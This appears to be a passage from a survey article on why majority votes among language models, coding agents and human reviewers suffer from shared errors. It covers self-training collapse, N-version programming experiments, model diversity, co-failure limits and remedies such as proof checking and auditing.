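If the model says "yes" 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another, the pushes are +0.048 and −0.048. A parameter that makes "yes" more likely on every question receives both, and they cancel. If chance then raises the probabilities to 62% and 42%, the pushes become +0.057 and −0.039, so the shared parameter moves further towards "yes" and the imbalance grows. When the answers are more confident, a similar shift corrects itself. Moving from 90% and 10% to 91% and 11% produces pushes of +0.067 and −0.076, which move the parameter back towards "no". In Ding's model, the shared tendency grows only while the probabilities are between about 21% and 79%.

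More training problems prolong this uncertain period. Each problem gets a smaller share of the updates and takes longer to settle on its own answer, while the shared parameter learns from all of them. The model collapses if the number of problems exceeds roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(0.096/F_0)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared influence, $F_0$ is the size of the push at the start, and Ding took the 2.6 from simulations. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit is about 370 problems if every majority starts at 60%, and about 1,900 if every majority starts at 70%. These limits resemble those in the experiments by He and colleagues only because of the choice of $\lambda$, which nobody has measured for a large language model.

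Ding tested the mechanism on a small network that judged which half of a six-digit string had the larger sum. A version built without the shared tendency never collapsed, and adding the tendency back made it collapse, which is good evidence about the cause in this network. Predictions from the network's initial state were much weaker: they were on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases and usually underestimated the risk of collapse.

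### When wrong votes cancel

The shared parameters can also spread correct reasoning from one question to another. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 83.4% on MATH-500 with single samples, while a majority vote of 64 samples from the original model scored 66.4%. Training could not have beaten that vote if it had only moved the model's answers to each question towards the original model's most common answer.

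Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that it is a mistake to treat each question separately, because an update combines many questions. They estimate that a question's own contribution to the update typically causes less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In five models, they compared the update from majority-vote rewards with the update from rewards based on true answers. The two pointed in the same direction, apart from noise due to the choice of questions. Errors on different questions pushed the parameters in unrelated directions and mostly cancelled out, while the useful parts of the updates added up.

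They then reversed 20% of the true rewards at random, and the expected update still pointed in the right direction, with a cosine of about 1. When they instead reversed the same share by a rule, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% by this rule, the cosine was −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly away from the truth.

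Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its own majority votes for 20 steps. Of the 66 hardest MATH-500 problems on which its majority had been wrong, 13 had a correct majority afterwards, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. But across the whole test, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training with true answers. The accuracy of single samples rose by 24 points after training with majority votes and by 26 points after training with true answers.

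These runs may have been too short to reach a collapse. They covered 5,120 problems (20 steps of 256), while Shafayat and colleagues' model had seen 6,400 to 9,600 at its peak. The errors in successive updates were also slightly correlated, so they accumulated a little faster than independent errors would. Wrong votes could cancel out early in training and still build up into a shared wrong answer later.

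### Preventing the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests was also close to its peak then.

They also had the untrained model vote once on every problem and kept those labels throughout, so a model that answers 1 to everything earns a reward only where the original majority was 1. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. But the labels can't improve with the model, and Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels supplied much less of the useful update than fresh votes did.

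A third remedy needs no answer key. Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the third of DAPO questions where the model's majority was largest. The model did not collapse in three passes, and its accuracy was comparable to that from training on all of DAPO with true answers. They warn that longer training might still cause a collapse. The result fits Ding's theory, in which confident answers resist a shared push.

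Ding tried to prevent the collapse by rewarding the small network for balancing its "yes" and "no" answers overall. The network no longer gave the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task.

Other methods use evidence from outside the vote. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a formal proof check determines whether the majority answer is rewarded. The study compared four ways to reward the samples when the check fails. Its own rule came within 0.1 points of training with true answers and beat a fallback to the majority vote by 6.1 points. Giving no reward was only 1.3 points worse than the best rule, so most of the advantage came from not rewarding unverified agreement. Rewarding the majority answer even when the check failed did worse than plain majority voting. The method works only on questions that a proof checker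 can handle, which excludes most disputes that oracles settle.

Some remedies keep the vote but change how training uses it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) blocks updates on the final answer, so training acts only on the reasoning before it. *CoRE* (2026) replaces the majority reward with a different measure of consensus. It reports gains of up to 7.5 points over voting when the samples disagree, but no clear difference when the majority is reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if the consensus is strong, and also marks some answers as wrong. A strict threshold would have kept question B out of training at the start, when the wrong answer had 60% of the votes. It would not help after five rounds of ordinary majority training, because the wrong answer would then have 98%.

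## Attempts to make the votes more independent

Shared mistakes weaken a vote whether the reporters are validators, paid workers or samples in a training run, and an obvious remedy is to make the reporters less alike. Engineers tried this with software long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams separately write a program to the same specification, all the versions run on each input, and the majority output counts. A bug in one version then does little harm if the other versions rarely fail on the same inputs.

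### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The programs decided from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 trial inputs, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million inputs that simulated real use.

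Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Voting still helped, as groups of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, 17 times fewer than a single program. If the failures had been independent, a majority of three would have failed on roughly 1.5 inputs in a million (3 × 0.0007²). An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 27.

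Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students blamed casual programming and weak testing. Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had never published a test of independence, and that a NASA group, which included one of the critics, had since reached the same conclusion with 20 programs from four universities. They also noted that programs with quite different bugs often failed on the same input, so finding few identical bugs does not show that failures are independent.

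Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can establish independence for software that must almost never fail. A feasible test would produce too few failures to show how often they coincide.

### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to get 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 trial inputs. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

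Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of all failures. The other 47 programs failed 173 times on average.

Most of the remaining failures came from one geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The results are consistent with 18 programs failing on the same 419 or so inputs. In that case, a group of three would fail on those inputs whenever it included at least two of the 18, as 31% of all possible groups do. In the experiment, 32% of the groups failed at least once. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. But none of the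 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex agent that passed the trial ever failed, so any one of them would have done better than the average mixed vote.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared the gain from voting with the gain expected if programs failed independently. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the gain expected from independent failures if they came from at least two models, but only 24% if they all came from one.

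Mixing models therefore reduced the overlap in failures, but single-model groups passed all the tests more often, 94% of the time compared with 91% for mixed groups. Stronger models probably supplied more of the single-model groups, because more of their programs survived an initial filter. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Groups written with the same prompt achieved 42% of the possible gain, and those written with different prompts achieved 44%.

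### Different prompts

Prompts are still the easiest thing to vary, so Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, varied them in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize (AIMO 3), a competition with 50 olympiad-level problems. Eight copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem, and the answer was chosen by a vote that gave slightly more weight to confident attempts. Some copies kept the original prompt. Others were told to start with small cases, to work backwards from the constraints, or to identify the type of problem and apply a standard technique.

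| Copies with the original prompt | Copies with other strategies | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| 5 | 3 | 40 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 |
| 2 | 6 | 38 |

The experiment shows neither a benefit nor a clear harm from the mixtures, although Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes performance worse. Each mixture ran only once, and all three scored within one standard deviation (1.7 problems) of the average for runs with the original prompt. The choice of model mattered much more. The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31 problems on average with the same number of attempts.

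Nitarach's explanation is that sampling at a high temperature had already removed the correlation between attempts. The calculation behind this claim cannot support it. For a problem on which $v$ of $N$ attempts are right, Nitarach estimates the correlation as

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\frac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)}-\hat p^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{v}{N}$$

Substituting $v = N\hat p$ reduces this to $-1/(N-1)$, so the estimate depends only on the number of attempts. It is always −0.14 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three. Attempts at a single problem may well be independent, as Bay and Yearick found for a different model, but it is the correlation across problems that limits a vote.

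A new strategy can also lower the correlation and still make the vote worse. Suppose eight copies answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 69% of the time, and $\rho$ is 0.5. Under the normal approximation from the first section, the majority is right about 71% of the time. If new prompts lower $\rho$ to 0.4 but also lower each copy's accuracy to 64%, the majority is right only 66% of the time. $\rho$ would have to fall to about 0.18 to make up for the lost accuracy. This may have happened to some extent in the competition, since the three alternative strategies solved 37, 39 and 36 problems when all eight copies used the same strategy.

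Giving copies of a model different evidence seems more promising than giving them different instructions. This worked for the three classifiers of speakers at city council meetings, which shared a model but received different input.

### Different models

Someone who picks different models faces the same trade-off between accuracy and correlation. The selection method in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* tries to balance the two. It starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds whichever model provides the most new information about the correct answer. If errors are equally likely whether the correct answer is yes or no, the information that model $j$ adds to a chosen set $S$ is

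$$I(Y;X_j) - I(X_j;X_S) + I(E_j;E_S)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $Y$ is the correct answer, $X$ stands for the models' answers and $E$ for their errors. The first term favours accurate models. The second penalises a model whose answers can be predicted from those of the models already chosen. This penalty alone would be too large, since accurate models agree largely because they are right. The third term offsets part of it when errors are related, because a rule for combining the answers can correct for a known relationship. For each pattern of answers, the method picks the verdict that was right most often in labelled data, rather than taking a majority vote.

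The study tested 12 models on 4,183 medical exam questions, each turned into two yes-or-no questions. Five models chosen this way did only slightly better than the five most accurate models or a single model. Their error rate was 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate and 16.9% for GPT-5-chat alone in one run. A rule without the third term chose weak models for variety, including a Llama model that was right only 66% of the time, and the group's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

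On general-knowledge questions, six chosen models had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate. Using all 13 models raised the error rate to about 17.1%. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns, but there were only 8,000 labelled examples to learn from, which left many patterns rare or missing.

The study also calculates the lowest error rate that an unlimited number of equally accurate models could reach:

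$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is each model's accuracy and $\rho$ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model errs. The average on the medical questions was 0.55. At that level, models that are each right 75% of the time would still be wrong together 18% of the time, however many of them voted.

Changing the weights within an existing panel has not worked much better. Reweighting AI judges usually recovered little of the lost accuracy, and discounting validators that behave alike can let a validator that votes at random decide the outcome.

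### Questions that every model gets wrong

A system that always outputs one of its members' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) puts the limit on such a system's accuracy at one minus the co-failure rate, which is the share of questions that every member gets wrong. This limit applies to votes and to *routers*, programs that choose which model should answer each question, but not to systems that can write a new answer.

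Pairwise correlations don't determine the co-failure rate. The made-up example below compares two cases in which three models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. In both cases, each model is wrong on 20 questions and each pair is wrong together on 10, so every pairwise error correlation is 0.375.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 70 | 60 |
| Exactly one wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly two wrong | 30 | 0 |
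| All three wrong | 0 | 10 |
| Highest possible accuracy | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 70% | 90% |

In case A, a perfect router could answer every question correctly, but a majority vote does worse than any single model. In case B, the vote reaches the limit.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 problems from MATH-500. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, a co-failure rate of 5.2%, so no vote or router could have been right on more than 94.8%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a co-failure rate of only 2.1%. On 63 hard programming problems, 18 models had a co-failure rate of 7.9%.

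The mathematics figure is probably too high, because the automatic grading may have rejected some right answers. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6%, barely more than the 82.3% that Zuo and colleagues measured for the much smaller Qwen3-8B before training. But Iyengar reports a similar rate for software repair, which is graded by tests. Of 500 real software issues, 26 (5.2%) went unsolved by all 175 systems that had attempted them.

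Question format also affects how often all the models are wrong together. Chen found no multiple-choice science questions that all 52 models got wrong, but with so many models, even random guessing would almost always produce at least one correct answer. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model got ten of them wrong.

Real systems perform well below the limit. On an easier mix of questions, perfect routing among 15 models would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%. A trained router achieved about 9% of that gain, and even this could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini, given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the best single model and so gained nothing. Majority votes by three models were on average less accurate than the best of the three alone.

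Mixing models helped when they were similarly accurate. In one test, three answers from different models beat three samples from the best model by 2.7 points on average. In mathematics the gain was 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

### Reading the reasoning

When at least one model is right, the written reasoning may show which one. Yang and colleagues built a system that compares reasoning instead of counting answers. It splits each solution into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, so the solutions form a tree. Where the tree branches, another model, the auditor, reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. The auditor then chooses the better-supported branch and moves on to the next disagreement.

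A model asked to judge a disagreement may simply follow the majority. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the auditor on disagreements with known answers, and varied which side had more support.

Auditing was about 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote across four ways of organising groups of models and four tests. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, it chose the right answer in 65% of the cases where only a minority had it and in 97% of the cases where the majority did. If the majority is right on 80 of 100 problems and only a minority is right on another 10, auditing would recover six or seven of the 10 and lose about two of the 80, giving about 84 right answers.

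The gain was smaller with stronger models. On GSM8K, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Auditing used 973 tokens per problem, compared with 1,762 for a judge that read the solutions in full. Neither figure includes the tokens used to write the solutions.

The auditor examines only the points where solutions differ, so it never checks a false step that they all share. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can recover little when every solution follows the same wrong reasoning. Even where solutions do differ, an auditor built on the same base model may accept the same false step. Using a different model as the auditor could reduce this risk, but the similarity between models suggests that some risk would remain.

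### Evidence from outside the models

Checks that don't rely on a model's judgment can catch mistakes that all the models share. Running a program shows whether it gives the right output, but only on the inputs tested. Iyengar compared a standard set of programming tests with a more thorough one. The standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A stronger model's wrong programs are probably closer to correct and fail only in unusual cases. Tests that were adequate for an old model may therefore be too weak for a new one.

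People who write tests can overlook the same cases as people who write programs. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the bugs that made several versions fail together. A language model that writes both a program and its tests could also overlook the same cases in both.

A proof checker is stricter, because it verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. But it cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. If one model translates the question for every reporter, a misreading affects them all.

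A proof checker usually can't handle questions about events in the world, so documents are the natural evidence for them. A document can show what a source reported, but not that the source was right. As Kota's test showed, models that share one set of search results also share its gaps. Separate searches would help, unless they all led to the same wrong article. In the bet on the mayoral race, naming the certified election count in advance as the deciding source would help more than adding validators, provided the validators looked it up.

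### Panels of people and models

Adding human votes could also make the votes more independent. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people were right on 62.5% of judgments about AI safety, and an AI model was right on 65.3%. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the errors of a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model. Always choosing the correct answer when either source gave it would yield 78% to 79% accuracy with a person and a model, and 74.9% with the two models. In practice, choosing between the human and AI answers was only slightly more accurate than using the better source alone.

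A second study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found gains of about one to two points, mostly on tests where people were nearly as accurate as the AI.

People helped more when they answered only the questions on which the AI was unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority of human raters 80.6%. The researchers assigned people questions on which the AI had low confidence, and on these people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human answers on those questions made the combined ratings significantly more accurate than the AI's alone. If those questions made up a tenth of the total, the gain would be about one percentage point. This approach can't catch mistakes that the AI makes confidently.

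Simply averaging human and AI answers may not be enough. In *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), plain averages of mixed groups scored between the all-human and all-AI groups. Mixed groups beat both when the researchers selected the members or weighted their answers by expertise.

All these benefits depend on people forming their own judgments. Suppose a model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and a human reviewer is also right on 80%, independently of the model. Both are then wrong on 4% of questions. If the reviewer instead copies the model's answer on half of the questions, both are wrong on 12%, three times as many.

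Showing reviewers the model's reasoning can have a similar effect. Kota cites a study in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the mixed discussions of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people saw arguments from two language models as soon as they entered the chat. Such arguments may help people reach better answers, but their votes are then no longer independent of the models. A panel can avoid this by recording each person's answer before showing them any AI output. Reviewers can still consult a chatbot privately, so the panel also needs something like the safeguards proposed for paid workers, which are spot checks or conditioning on a model's labels.

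| Remedy | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | No clear effect in AIMO 3: 38 to 40 problems solved, compared with 39.3 | Almost none |
| Models chosen for the information they add | Error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models | Several models per question and thousands of labelled examples |
| Auditing the reasoning | About 3.2 points better than a majority vote, but under 1 point with a stronger model | Full written solutions and a trained auditor |
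| Running code | Catches many shared errors, but standard tests passed 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs | Thorough tests, renewed as models improve |
| Proof checking | In *JURY-RL*, within 0.1 points of training with true answers | A formal version of each question |
| Retrieved documents | Three models with the same search results were worth about 1.4 votes | Separate searches or a deciding source named in advance |
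| People for low-confidence questions | 71.3% right, compared with 60.5% for the AI | Paid time and safeguards against copying |
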